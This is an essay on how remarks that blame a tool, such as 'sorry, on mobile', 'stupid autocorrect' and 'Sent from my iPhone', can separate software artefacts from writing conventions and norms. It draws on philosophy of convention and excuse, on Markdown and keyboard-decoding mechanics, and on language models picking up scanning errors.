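# Remarks that blame the tool: what "sorry, on mobile" and "damn autocorrect" show about norms in text

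## What a remark that blames the tool says

People often blame their phone, computer or software for some feature of their text. Someone might open a forum post with "on mobile, sorry for formatting" and then write four hundred words without a paragraph break. Someone else might text "I think there dog got out" and follow it with "*their, stupid autocorrect". An email about a meeting might end with "Sent from my iPhone".

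The post and the text message each contain a disowning remark, which is a piece of text that attributes a feature of the surrounding text to a tool and not to the writer's choice. It is doubtful whether the email contains one. Some patterns in text are there because writers keep to them, and others because a keyboard, a scanner or a mail program put them there, and the two can look the same on the screen. When a writer blames the tool and is right, readers learn that one feature of one message came from the tool. Such remarks are therefore of interest to anyone who tries to learn from a mass of text how people write, whether a linguist or a newcomer to a forum, and they may help a computer program with the same task.

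### Patterns, conventions and norms

A regularity is any feature that recurs across many texts, whatever its cause. An artefact is a regularity that comes from the tools or process that made the text, and that nobody chose as a way of writing.

Digitised Polish print contains artefacts alongside spellings that people chose. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) gathered about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, nearly all of it from scans that software had turned into text. Many of the periodicals spell *-cja* as *-cya*, as in *komisya* for modern *komisja* (commission). The same files also contain pages where the software ran two columns together, so that lines from one alternate with lines from the other. Kocur drew twenty passages and tried to correct them by hand. Eleven needed only 30 edits in 4,434 characters, and in these Kocur left old spellings such as *blizko*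 alone because they were right for their time. The other nine could not be repaired because the context did not settle what had originally been printed. Telling period spellings from scanning errors took a reader who knew the period, and a program that only counts sequences of characters has no obvious way to do it.

A convention is a regularity that people keep to because others keep to it and expect it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, situations where people gain by fitting their actions together and there is more than one way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. Take a regularity R in what the members of a population do in some recurring situation. R is a convention when:

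- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, on condition that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some rival regularity R′, on condition that at least all but one did that instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.) The definition includes the rival R′ because conventions are arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. Eating is also a regularity, but it isn't a convention, since people would eat whether or not others did.

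Polish spelling had two competing regularities, *-cya* and *-cja*, which correspond to Lewis's R and R′. Both appeared in print long before the Academy of Learning made *-cja* the only standard form in 1918, and each periodical was mostly consistent in its own usage. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the *-cja* type in about 5% of cases and *Dziennik Polski* in 98%. So the population that held to a spelling seems to have been the staff of a newspaper more than the speakers of a language. The interleaved columns produced by scanning software fail Lewis's test, because no editor wanted them on condition that the other papers had them too, and nobody would have had a reason to keep the pattern up without the software.

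A norm is a standard that people hold one another to, so departures from it call for correction, criticism or excuse. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how social rules differ from shared habits. Both are regularities of behaviour, so an observer who recorded only how often people did something could not tell them apart. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, identifies three differences in Hart's account. Members of a group that has a rule criticise those who break it, regard that criticism as legitimate, and treat the pattern of behaviour as a common standard, whereas people who share a habit need not even be aware of the pattern. People can also criticise themselves for breaking a rule. Shapiro gives the example of a man who accepts that men should bare their heads in church and says, "It was wrong of me not to take off my hat last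 Sunday."

Accepting a rule in this sense does not require moral conviction. Hart allows that a mere wish to do as others do is enough, so people can accept a rule about paragraph breaks even though few have moral convictions about them.

Conventions and norms overlap a good deal, but philosophers dispute how closely they are connected. Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's definition of convention contains no "ought". She also describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few of its members still send them. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because he requires near-complete conformity. He anticipated the objection about "ought" and replied that conventions tend to become norms. If other people expect and prefer that someone conform, and conforming also suits that person's own preferences, then other things being equal the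 person ought to conform, and those who see a failure will respond with reproach or distrust. Gilbert answers that a tendency is not an essential link, because rational agents could keep up a convention in Lewis's sense without ever enforcing it.

This dispute affects how we study text. Counting can reveal a regularity, which may be a convention, but it is much worse at finding norms. A standard that most people break, like sending thank-you notes, hardly shows in the counts. To find it, we have to look for people correcting, complaining or apologising.

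### Sorting the remarks

In Hart's terms, the correction in "*their, stupid autocorrect" is a small act of self-criticism, since the writer treats "their" as the standard and "there" as a breach of it. The grumble blames autocorrect for the breach. Together they make an excuse, in which the writer admits that something was wrong but denies full responsibility for it.

Writers can also correct a mistake without complaining about its cause. In *What the Duck??*, a student project in linguistics at the University of Colorado, Needham and Schwarz (2020) studied how people deal with mistakes in text messages. They treat the asterisk as a written counterpart of what conversation analysts call self-repair, in which a speaker fixes a slip before the other person's turn begins. Some texters send only the corrected word, some add commentary on the mistake and some let it stand; sometimes the other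 person corrects it. Without commentary, a correction such as "*their" shows the standard the writer accepts but doesn't blame anything for the mistake, which could have come from software, a thumb or a shaky grasp of spelling.

The asterisk is a good candidate for a convention. In one exchange that Needham and Schwarz analyse, a texter typed "Play cool" for "Okay cool" and then sent the correction "Okay" without an asterisk. The other person took it as a reply to something earlier, and the conversation broke down until the two worked out what had gone wrong.

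One apology is evidence about one person. Hart's rules belong to groups, so we can speak of a norm with any confidence only if many writers make such remarks and nobody tells them they didn't need to.

The remarks differ in four ways that affect how much anyone can learn from them.

| | "on mobile, sorry for formatting" | "*their, stupid autocorrect" | "Sent from my iPhone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the line? | A person | A person | The software, unless the user changed it |
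| Does it name the feature? | Loosely | Yes, by giving the right word | No |
| Where does it stand? | Before the feature | After the feature | At the end of the message |
| Does it blame the tool or only mention it? | Blames, by implication | Blames | Only mentions |

Authorship comes first because only a person can hold to a standard and regret falling short of it. Naming the error matters because it saves the reader from guessing. "Formatting" could mean missing paragraph breaks, a broken link or a list that collapsed into one line. With "*their", the reader only has to work out which earlier word it replaces, which is easy in "I think there dog got out".

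The position of a remark matters to human readers, who can make allowances after a warning at the top but see an asterisked correction only after stumbling over the error. It matters more to a program that processes text strictly in order, because a remark can change the program's predictions only about the text that follows. Warnings at the top have a weakness, though, because the writer may have typed "sorry for formatting" before formatting anything.

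Even the forum poster who writes "sorry, on mobile" blames the tool a little indirectly, using a comma in place of "because". A poster who opens with "writing this on the train" only mentions a circumstance. A charitable reader may infer an excuse from it, but the writer has not made one.

The default signature, a line that software adds unless the user removes it, differs from the other cases in nearly every respect. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes the signature in its Mail app as text that "appears automatically at the bottom of every message you send", and explains how to edit it. The default wording is "Sent from my iPhone". MacRumors, a news site about Apple products, calls the line a subtle advertisement for the device, which seems right. It contains no apology, mentions no fault, and appears under flawless and careless emails alike. Readers may still take it as a reason to forgive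 a typo, but on the definitions above the unedited line is not a disowning remark. It is an artefact of the mail program, just as a swapped word is an artefact of autocorrect. Anyone who searched a collection of emails for lines that name a device, hoping to learn what people apologise for, would also find all these signatures, which are not evidence of anyone's standards.

A user might change the line to "Sent from my phone, please excuse typos". A person has then written the remark, and it names a feature and offers an excuse. But the user wrote it only once, and the software attaches it to every later message, including those without typos. The remark is good evidence that this user regards typos as faults, but poor evidence that any particular message contains one or that the phone was to blame.

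### Why a language model may copy both

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. To generate text, it picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a vast quantity of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next somewhat more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,000 gives about ten. The penalty does not depend on why the token was there. If "iPhone" usually follows "Sent from my" at the end of an email, the model lowers its penalty by predicting "iPhone",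 whether a person typed the word or a mail program inserted it.

So a model should pick up conventions, and Kocur's Polish models did. Kocur trained three of them from scratch on the old print and compared them with two models of modern Polish. When given a passage in period spelling to continue, Kocur's models kept to that spelling, while the modern ones did so only partly. For the largest of the three, loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on vocabulary from after 1918 than on period vocabulary, a gap that the modern models did not show. These results concern spelling and vocabulary, and don't show what the models did with the scrambled columns.

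*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces one such artefact, the term "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. It seems to have arisen when the digitisation of two 1950s papers joined words from adjacent columns. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch (2025) quoted the relevant lines of a 1959 article, where one column mentions "the vegetative cell wall" and the other "electron microscopy".

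Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to see how they would continue them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of the later GPT-3.5, the seventeen most likely continuations all contained the term, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next candidate. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages. Because the prompts came from the papers where the error began, the test shows that the models had retained the term and would produce it when prompted this way, but not how often they would produce it unprompted.

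The term also appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. The publisher Elsevier first defended the term, then issued a correction. If Elsevier had kept defending it, other authors might have begun to use it because their colleagues did, which is roughly how a convention starts.

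Deleting everything that looks like a machine error is risky because it can remove real content. Kocur's pipeline dropped lines of four or more words when fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. The rule was a sensible way to filter out failed scans, but it also removed price lists and tables, and the dropped lines held 52% of all the digits in the text.

A model that predicts both kinds of pattern well may learn that *-cya* occurs among other old spellings and garbled lines among more garbled lines. It could still have no way to tell which of the two a writer would stand by. In a disowning remark, the writer says that they don't stand by a feature, often within a line or two of it. These remarks can't help with everything. The scientists of the 1950s, for example, had no chance to apologise for a scanning fault that arose long after they had finished writing. But people who post and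 text see much of what their tools have done to their writing, and some of them mention it. Can their remarks help a language model in training, or the people who prepare its training text, to separate artefacts from conventions?

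## How devices and software leave patterns in text

A forum post passes through several programs before it reaches a reader. On a phone, the keyboard software turns taps into words. An editing box holds the words until the writer presses "post", the site stores the text it receives, and another program turns the stored text into a web page. Any of these programs can leave a pattern in the text. It matters which one did, because writers can see some changes before posting and fix or apologise for them, while other changes happen only afterwards.

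### How paragraphs collapse

The forum poster who apologised for formatting and then wrote four hundred words in one block may well have pressed return between paragraphs. Many sites use Markdown, a notation that lets people type plain symbols, such as asterisks around a word, which a program converts into italics, headings or lists. Starting a new paragraph in Markdown takes a blank line, not just a single return. According to *8.2 Paragraphs* in the manual for Pandoc, a document converter, a newline counts as a space.

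Suppose someone types "My dog is four.", presses return once and types "She hates the vet."

1. The return key puts a newline character into the editing box, which shows two lines.
2. The writer presses "post", and the text goes to the site with the newline still in it.
3. The Markdown program finds no blank line, so it puts both sentences into one paragraph. In the scheme of CommonMark, a project to specify Markdown exactly, the newline becomes a "softbreak" inside that paragraph.
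4. The program writes the softbreak into the page's code as a newline or a space. Browsers display either one as a space, and the reader sees a single line.

The writer could have kept the lines apart by leaving a blank line between them, or by ending the first line with a backslash or two spaces. A newcomer is unlikely to guess that two spaces would work, or to see them in someone else's text. The editing box can also show line breaks that disappear from the finished text. In the note-taking program Obsidian, pressing Enter once starts a new line in the note, but the finished view runs the two lines together.

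Markdown doesn't treat a single return as a line break because people who write plain text often break their lines by hand to keep them short. John Gruber, who created Markdown, took plain-text email as his main inspiration. In *Default line break handling is inconvenient*, a discussion on CommonMark's forum, one participant posted a paragraph of Gruber's with a return at the end of every line. If each return counted, the paragraph would come out ragged. Only one of the 25 Markdown programs the participant compared would have kept the breaks.

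The person who started the discussion wanted single returns kept, because Chinese forums are full of notices that give the fee, time and place of an event on separate lines. Another participant quoted the documentation of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which says that GitHub keeps single returns in comments because ignoring them "causes a huge number of unintentional formatting errors". So the company had looked at its users' run-together lines and concluded that most were artefacts.

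On Reddit, using a phone may make the collapse of line breaks more likely. According to the Markdown Guide, an independent reference site, Reddit's website opens with a rich text editor, which shows formatting as writers apply it, and offers Markdown as an option. *Reddit formatting*, a help page by the r/dramione community, adds that the mobile app has only the Markdown mode. *Enter a New Line on Reddit on iPhone or iPad*, a how-to page, tells iPhone users to type two spaces before pressing return, but warns that the phone will turn two quick spaces into a full stop, which prevents the line break.

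Outsiders wrote these guides, and Reddit can change its editors at any time, so "on mobile" may have been a better explanation in some years than in others. Even when it is a good explanation, it is the site's rule, not the phone, that joins the lines, and someone at a desktop who switches to Markdown gets the same block of text. A phone user who apologises is right that they didn't choose the block, but slightly wrong about which tool produced it. The editor can also vary within one site. According to the help pages for its workplace product, Stack Overflow offers a visual editor for questions and answers but not for comments.

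A newline that disappears from the displayed post can survive in the stored text and sometimes in the page's code. A researcher who downloads the original Markdown therefore gets two lines where copying the displayed page would give one. A collection of the original text could contain "sorry for formatting" above paragraphs that look well divided.

### How autocorrect picks a word

Autocorrect works earlier, inside the keyboard. Google's engineers have published a good deal about theirs, beginning with Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues (2017), in *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers*. The core of the software is a decoder, a program that receives the points where a finger touched the screen and searches for the words that best match them. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) gives the search as a formula:

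w* = argmax P(w | x) = argmax P(x | w) P(w)

Here x is the series of touch points, w is a candidate sequence of words, and w* is the candidate with the highest score. P(x | w) is the probability that someone who meant w would touch those points, and it comes from a spatial model of the keys. P(w) comes from a language model and does not depend on where the finger landed. The second equality is Bayes' rule, with P(x) left out because it is the same for every candidate.

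Ouyang and colleagues imagine a keyboard that changes "you're far" to "you're fat". R and T are neighbours on the keyboard. The spatial model is typically a bell curve centred on each key, so a tap at distance d from a key's centre has a likelihood proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ measures how widely people's taps scatter. If, for illustration, σ is 0.4 of a key's width and the last tap lands 0.4 of a key's width from the centre of R and 0.6 from the centre of T, the tap alone favours "far" by exp(0.2/0.32), or about 1.9 to 1. But if the language model makes "fat" three times as likely as "far" after "you're", the keyboard favours "fat" by about 1.6 to 1, even though the tap landed on R.

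The keyboard replaces the letters the user hit only if the best candidate outscores them by some margin, and Ouyang and colleagues added a further penalty for overriding something that is already a word. If that penalty halved the score of "fat", "far" would stay. When engineers raise the margin, the keyboard spoils fewer correct words but leaves more typos in place.

Autocorrect's errors are real words because its candidates come from a word list. Keyboard language models typically use a fixed vocabulary (64,000 words, for example) from which people have removed misspellings by hand. Non-words still get into messages when the keyboard finds no confident replacement and leaves the user's letters alone, so "tjis" for "this" is probably the user's own typing error. "Fat" for "far" is harder to attribute because a thumb that lands on T instead of R can also produce it, and the writer could then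 wrongly blame autocorrect. Swiping across the keys makes real-word errors more likely. On a standard keyboard, "pit", "pot" and "put" all have the same ideal path, a straight line from P to T, so only the language model can distinguish them.

The user's history also affects the result. The decoder can draw on phrases the user has typed before and names from the contact list, which it keeps in a separate, constantly updated model. *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (2022) also describes shifting the assumed centre of each key on Google's keyboard to suit the user's taps, which brought small gains in speed and accuracy. Identical taps can therefore produce different words on two phones. Because a person's autocorrect errors lean towards words that person already uses, they are harder for a reader to tell from deliberate choices.

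The errors also change when the software does. Older keyboard language models use only the last few words as context. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) proposed replacing the one in Google's keyboard with a neural network that uses more of the preceding text, which should change the mistakes as well as reduce them.

Users often catch a bad correction and undo it. *The Machine Intelligence Behind Gboard* (Beaufays and Riley, 2017) explains how Google's engineers used these reversals. Nobody could transcribe millions of touch sequences by hand, so the team trained its new spatial model partly on reverted autocorrections, treating them as evidence of error. Undoing a correction disowns it without words and leaves no trace in the message, so the remarks that readers see mostly concern errors the writer noticed too late to undo.

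### How many errors there are

Ouyang and colleagues cite error rates of 8–9% per letter on touch screens. If these errors occurred independently, about a third of five-letter words would contain at least one. Most errors never reach a reader, because the keyboard or the writer corrects them.

To measure the keyboard's accuracy without user corrections, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to enter English sentences quickly on a phone and leave their mistakes unfixed. The test covered over 3,000 tapped words and as many swiped ones. Google's previous decoder had a word error rate of 6.31% for tapping and 11.90% for swiping. The new one lowered these to 5.07% for tapping, or about one wrong word in twenty, and 9.20% for swiping. It improved partly because it could revise a word after the next one was entered, as when it changed "a while lot of something" to "a whole lot of something".

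People do check what they type in everyday life. For *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour*, Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues (2018) recorded the typing of 12 people aged 25 to 35 for 28 days, using a phone keyboard that suggested words but did not autocorrect. They kept the 1,629 sessions in which people wrote texts, chat messages, emails or social media posts. One keystroke in five was a backspace, and most corrections were short, which suggests that people checked their words every few letters. Even so, the average session contained about two words that the spell-checker flagged.

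That figure means the checker flagged about one word in three, since an average session lasted 21 seconds at 17.5 words a minute, or roughly six words. Some of the flagged words were probably names, slang or abbreviations that aren't in a dictionary. The checker also examined each word as the user finished it, before any later correction, and it could not detect a real word used in the wrong place. The study is therefore better evidence of how much people correct than of how many errors they send.

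Failed corrections seem to annoy people, which may help explain the "stupid" in "stupid autocorrect". Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022), in *Auto-Cucumber*, had 20 students copy 30 phrases each on their own phones. One group had perfect autocorrection and another had none. In the other groups, it failed 10% or 20% of the time, supplying the dictionary word with the fewest letters changed. When checked against an Android keyboard, this imitation gave the same output 94% of the time. Autocorrection affected how frustrated people felt and how demanding they found the task, and those with the perfect version typed fastest. With about five people per group, the study is too small to estimate the size of these effects reliably. Its test of typing speed also appears to treat repeated measurements from the same person as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty of any difference.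 In pilot runs, failure rates above 25% left people extremely confused.

Phones may affect how much people write as well as how accurately they write it. According to Beaufays and Riley, typing on a mobile device is roughly 35% slower than on a physical keyboard, which gives people a reason to be brief. The sessions that Komninos and colleagues recorded averaged only about 34 keystrokes, but chat messages may be just as short on a computer, and the study included no computers. A fair test would compare the same kind of text from both devices, such as hotel reviews. Ideally, it would assign the device at random, because people who review a hotel from the lobby may differ in other ways from people who wait until they get home.

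### Capitals, quotation marks and dashes

Phones and word processors also make small changes that don't correct mistakes. Many capitalise the first letter of a sentence, turn straight quotation marks into curly ones and join two hyphens into a dash. Some websites also turn hyphens into dashes. CTAN, an archive of software for the typesetting system TeX, displays two hyphens as a short dash and three as a long one. A long dash on a web page may therefore be the writer's deliberate choice or an automatic change made by a phone or the website. Some readers now take it as a sign that a chatbot wrote the text, which is unfair to people whose phones insert it automatically.

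A message all in lower case is more likely to be deliberate if it was written on a phone that capitalises by default, because the writer has to turn the feature off or undo it each time. On a typewriter, missing capitals might only show that the writer was in a hurry. Judging whether a writer chose a feature of a text therefore requires knowing what the software would have done if left alone.

### Is it the phone or a style?

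Readers often can't tell whether a device or program produced a pattern in a text. In the Straight Dope Message Board thread *Creating a post where every sentence is one line*, someone asked why so many people were making every sentence its own paragraph, and wondered whether they were posting from phones. Several posters took the pattern for makeshift bullet points, and one of them added, "I'm on a phone and I don't post that way." Others said they did it on purpose, because short paragraphs are easier to read on a wide monitor or because nobody reads a wall of text. One traced the habit to a boss who skimmed emails and missed anything in the middle of a paragraph.

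Some replies did point to devices. One poster noticed that a sentence took up two lines in the quick-reply box but only one in the finished post, so writers who went by the box would think their paragraphs were longer than they were. Another pressed return after each sentence only when posting from a phone, because they were often interrupted there and found separate lines easier to proofread.

The person who proofreads on a phone is the hardest to classify. The phone prompted the line breaks, and the same person might write ordinary paragraphs on a computer. But they chose the breaks and gave a sensible reason for them, so the breaks are not an artefact. "On mobile" would correctly explain the breaks, but it would be a poor excuse because nothing went wrong.

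A few voluntary answers can't show how common each cause is, but they do show that one pattern can have several causes at once, and that the people who produce it may disagree about whether it needs defending. One participant asked whether posts on a message board had any style rules, and on what basis anyone could criticise their form. The poster who broke lines on the phone felt self-conscious about typing two spaces after each sentence, and admitted the fault but blamed a teacher instead of a tool: "I know it's incorrect but it's how I was taught".

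### What writers never see

Whether writers explain a fault in their text depends partly on whether they can see it. In one well-known case, Microsoft's mail program Outlook replaced a typed ":)" with a smiley from Wingdings, a font of small pictures in which the capital letter J appears as a smiling face. Outlook therefore sent a letter J with an instruction to display it in Wingdings. If the recipient's mail program ignored the instruction or lacked the font, the recipient saw a stray J. Recipients wondered what the letter meant, while senders saw a smiley and had no reason to explain anything. An archive that saved these emails as plain text would keep the J but lose the font information that explains it.

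The other fault appeared in early November 2017. After an update to iOS, the iPhone's operating system, many users found that typing the letter "i" produced a capital A followed by a question mark in a box. This affected the pronoun "I", one of the most common words in English. Apple suggested setting up a text replacement for the letter as a workaround, and corrected the fault on 9 November with iOS 11.1.1. Senders could see the error in their own messages, so they could blame the phone. Because the fault was so brief, a message's date and device, if recorded, would also help considerably to identify it even if the sender made no remark.

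Spell-checkers have produced errors that writers could see but overlooked. Some older ones had only the hyphenated form "co-operation" in their dictionaries and suggested replacing "cooperation" with "Cupertino", the name of a city in California. As a result, official documents referred to the "South Asian Association for Regional Cupertino". In 2008 the American Family Association, a Christian campaigning group, had its website replace every "gay" with "homosexual". The group had chosen this as a policy but presumably did not intend it to apply to surnames, and the website published an article that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual".

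The most common traces of software in text are ones that writers have no reason to disown. When autocorrect turns "tjis" into "this", the writer may not notice. Much of the correct spelling in phone messages is partly due to the keyboard. Anyone who used those messages to judge how well people spell, or how much care they take over it, would credit the writers with corrections that the software made.

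## What an excuse shows about the norm

Writers blame their tools when they think something has gone wrong. Nobody apologises because autocorrect turned "tjis" into "this". The blame therefore carries more information than a record of the device would. From "sorry for the formatting, on mobile", a reader can infer where the formatting came from and, more safely, how the writer thinks posts ought to look.

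### Excuses and justifications

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguishes two ways to answer an accusation of having done something bad, inept or otherwise untoward. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. Austin's example is a dropped tea tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because it presents the crash as worth causing, while "there was a wasp" is an excuse.

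The sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968) adopted this distinction in *Accounts*. They call both kinds of answer accounts, and define an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". A soldier who has killed in battle might say that the enemy deserved it (a justification) or that killing is wrong but he was under orders (an excuse). They add that people don't ask for accounts of routine behaviour. In 1960s America, hardly anyone asked a married couple why they kept up a home and raised their children, and anyone who did would have seemed to be joking or unwell.

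Austin similarly argues that we say someone did a thing "inadvertently" or "on purpose" only when something about it was out of the ordinary. A man who yawns alone at bedtime just yawns, neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Likewise, nobody opens a forum post by explaining why it has spaces between the words.

A writer can defend a post without paragraph breaks in either of Austin's ways. "Sorry it's one big block, I'm on my phone" is an excuse, while "I left out the breaks because I want you to read it in one breath" is a justification. A remark that mentions the phone can be either. Someone who writes "on mobile, so I'll keep this short" has chosen to be brief and thinks the choice is sensible, but someone who writes "on mobile, sorry this is so short" is admitting a fault. A search for "on mobile" would find both, though only the second is a disowning remark.

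Some pleas are hard to classify as excuses or justifications. Austin mentions provocation, which could mean "he made me lose control" or "he had it coming". Similarly, the forum member who put each sentence on its own line when using a phone, because that made proofreading easier, could have said "on mobile" to excuse the formatting or to justify it.

### The two implications

Suppose someone writes "sorry for the formatting, on mobile" above a block of four hundred words. Inferring a norm from this remark takes four steps.

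1. The writer apologises for the formatting, and so treats it as a fault.
2. A feature is a fault only by some standard. The writer therefore recognises a standard that the block breaches, perhaps that long posts should have paragraphs.
3. The writer gives the phone as the reason, and so denies having chosen the block.
4. If members of the forum held one another to writing in blocks, a block would need no apology. The remark is therefore evidence against a norm of writing in blocks and for a norm of breaking them up.

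It is evidence and not proof, because the writer may have misjudged the forum. Newcomers sometimes apologise for things that nobody minds.

The second step works even if the writer doesn't care about paragraphs. Someone who apologises only because the other members are strict still gives evidence of their strictness, which is what makes the standard a norm. Most apologisers are probably also claiming something about their own intentions. The University of Cambridge, summarising one of its researchers' work, describes a good excuse as one that shows we acted wrongly although our underlying intentions were adequate. On this view, the poster who blames the phone is claiming to have meant to write something readable.

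The denial in step 3 is much easier to get wrong, or to fake, than the admission in step 1. Austin observes that people making excuses will say almost anything, because they are flustered or anxious to escape blame. Someone who never learned the difference between "there" and "their" may blame autocorrect once a friend points out the mistake. That person is wrong about the cause, and perhaps lying, but now regards "there" as an error or at least knows that the friend does. A false excuse can therefore be good evidence of a standard, since people have little reason to invent an excuse for something they think nobody will object to.

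Justifications are also evidence of standards. A writer who explains that lower case feels friendlier knows that some readers expect capitals, but chose lower case and is disputing the standard or claiming an exemption from it. If most explanations for lower case on a forum were excuses, we could infer that the members largely accept the rule about capitals. A majority of justifications would show only that the rule has defenders somewhere.

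The norm behind an excuse can be hard to identify. A correction such as "*their" supplies the right word, but "sorry for the formatting" leaves readers to guess whether the writer wanted blank lines, a bulleted list or a working link. Austin admired the much more exact account given by Finney, an asylum attendant tried for manslaughter in 1874 after he scalded a patient to death in the bath. Finney told the magistrate that he had asked the patient to get out, that a new attendant had distracted him with a question, and that he had then turned the wrong tap. He described each act separately, so it was clear which one had gone wrong, whereas the lawyers and the judge used "accident", "mistake" and "inadvertence" as if they were interchangeable. The jury acquitted him. A poster who wrote "I pressed return between paragraphs but the site ran them together" would be as helpful, but few people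 take that much trouble over a forum post.

The excuses people accept for breaking a norm also show how strict it is. Austin says we can plead that we trod on a snail inadvertently, but not on a baby. He also notes that few excuses clear us completely, and most only reduce the blame. A poster who blames the phone still chose to post from it, without waiting for a computer or looking up the blank-line rule. So the norm behind "sorry, on mobile" is probably weaker than "use paragraphs", and closer to "use paragraphs if it isn't too much trouble".

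### What kind of excuse blames a tool?

Without claiming that their list is complete, Scott and Lyman name four common types of excuse: appeals to accident, to a lack of knowledge or free will, to biological drives, and to somebody else's behaviour, which they call scapegoating. "Stupid autocorrect" fits better under accident than under scapegoating, because for Scott and Lyman scapegoating means blaming other people.

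An appeal to accident works, in their view, because everyone knows the hazards and because accidents don't keep happening to the same person. Someone who keeps having the same accident gets a reputation for clumsiness, and a person who always blames traffic for being late stops being believed. Autocorrect is an odd case because its errors do keep happening to the same people, such as those with unusual surnames. The excuse may survive because most readers have the same trouble with the same software.

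Austin wrote that "a wrong spelling may be a slip, but hardly an accident", because we expect people to get rule-governed things like spelling absolutely right. He was writing when typewriters printed whatever key the typist hit. His story about two donkeys suggests why autocorrect changes the case. If I shoot your donkey because I took it for mine, I have shot it by mistake. If I aim at my donkey and the animals move as I fire, I have shot yours by accident. A texter who believes that "there" is the possessive has made a mistake, and one whose thumb lands on the wrong key has made a slip. But if a texter typed "their" correctly and didn't see the keyboard replace it, the misspelling is close to an accident.

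The poster with the missing paragraphs could instead plead ignorance. Many people who press return once don't know that the site will join the lines. For them, "on mobile" is a rough substitute for "I don't know how to make this thing do paragraphs".

### Why "Sent from my iPhone" is weaker evidence

Scott and Lyman distinguish accounts from explanations, which concern events where untoward behaviour is not at issue. An unedited "Sent from my iPhone" is at most an explanation, and the sender hasn't really offered one, since the mail program adds the line.

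A "sent from my phone" line in an email is some indirect evidence that a feature of the text, such as a swapped word or a missing capital, was not chosen. The line makes it likely that the email came from a phone, which makes it somewhat more likely that the phone caused the feature. But people also make deliberate choices on phones, and the line doesn't point to any particular feature.

A default signature such as "Sent from my iPhone" is almost no evidence that the sender recognises a standard, because it appears under careful and careless emails alike. Some people deliberately keep it as an excuse for any typos, but the recipient can't distinguish them from people who never opened the settings.

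### One post, with invented rates

Bayes' rule shows how much a single remark should change a reader's mind. Take a post without paragraph breaks, and suppose for simplicity that there are only two possibilities. Either the tool removed the breaks (T) or the writer chose to leave them out (C). Let R stand for a remark that blames the tool. Then

P(T | R) = P(R | T) P(T) / [P(R | T) P(T) + P(R | C) P(C)]

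Every rate in what follows is invented. Before looking for a remark, the reader thinks that the tool is responsible with a probability of 40% and the writer's choice with a probability of 60%. Writers add a remark in 10% of the tool cases and in 0.5% of the chosen ones. (The 0.5% covers people who left out the breaks on purpose and then blamed the phone anyway.) In a thousand such posts, the reader should expect these numbers:

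| Invented example | Remark | No remark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool removed the breaks | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Writer left them out | 3 | 597 | 600 |
| All posts | 43 | 957 | 1,000 |

Of the 43 posts with a remark, 40 are tool cases, so a remark raises the probability that a post is a tool case from 40% to about 93%. Of the 957 posts without one, 360 are tool cases, so the lack of a remark lowers the probability only to about 38%.

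The difference is easier to see in odds. The odds that the tool was responsible start at 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. A remark is twenty times as likely in a tool case as in a chosen one (10% against 0.5%), so it multiplies the odds by 20, to about 13 to 1. The absence of a remark is nearly as likely in a tool case (90%) as in a chosen one (99.5%), so it multiplies the odds by about 0.9, which barely changes them.

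Silence is weak evidence here because most people say nothing when a tool causes a fault in their text. They may not notice the fault, may not be able to see it on their own screen, or may not care. If writers mentioned the tool in 90% of the cases where it was at fault, silence would lower the probability that the tool was responsible to about 6%. The 360 cases where the tool was at fault but the writer didn't mention it are the main difficulty for anyone labeling a whole collection of posts.

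The strength of a remark as evidence depends more on the ratio between the two rates than on how common remarks are. If both rates were a tenth as high, so that people blamed the tool in 1% of the tool cases and 0.05% of the chosen ones, a remark would still raise the probability that the tool was the cause to 93%, and silence would leave it just below 40%. But if people falsely blamed the tool in 5% of the chosen cases and still blamed it in 10% of the tool cases, a remark would raise the probability only to 57%. If the rates were equal, a remark would not change the probability.

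### What the tool explains away

In that example, each post had exactly one cause, so a larger share for the tool meant a smaller share for choice. A real post can have both causes. For example, someone who likes writing in unbroken blocks may also be using an editor that would have removed any paragraph breaks.

When we observe an effect that either of two causes could have produced, learning that one of them was at work makes the other less probable. Statisticians call this explaining away. For example, a wet lawn is some evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once we learn that the sprinkler was on.

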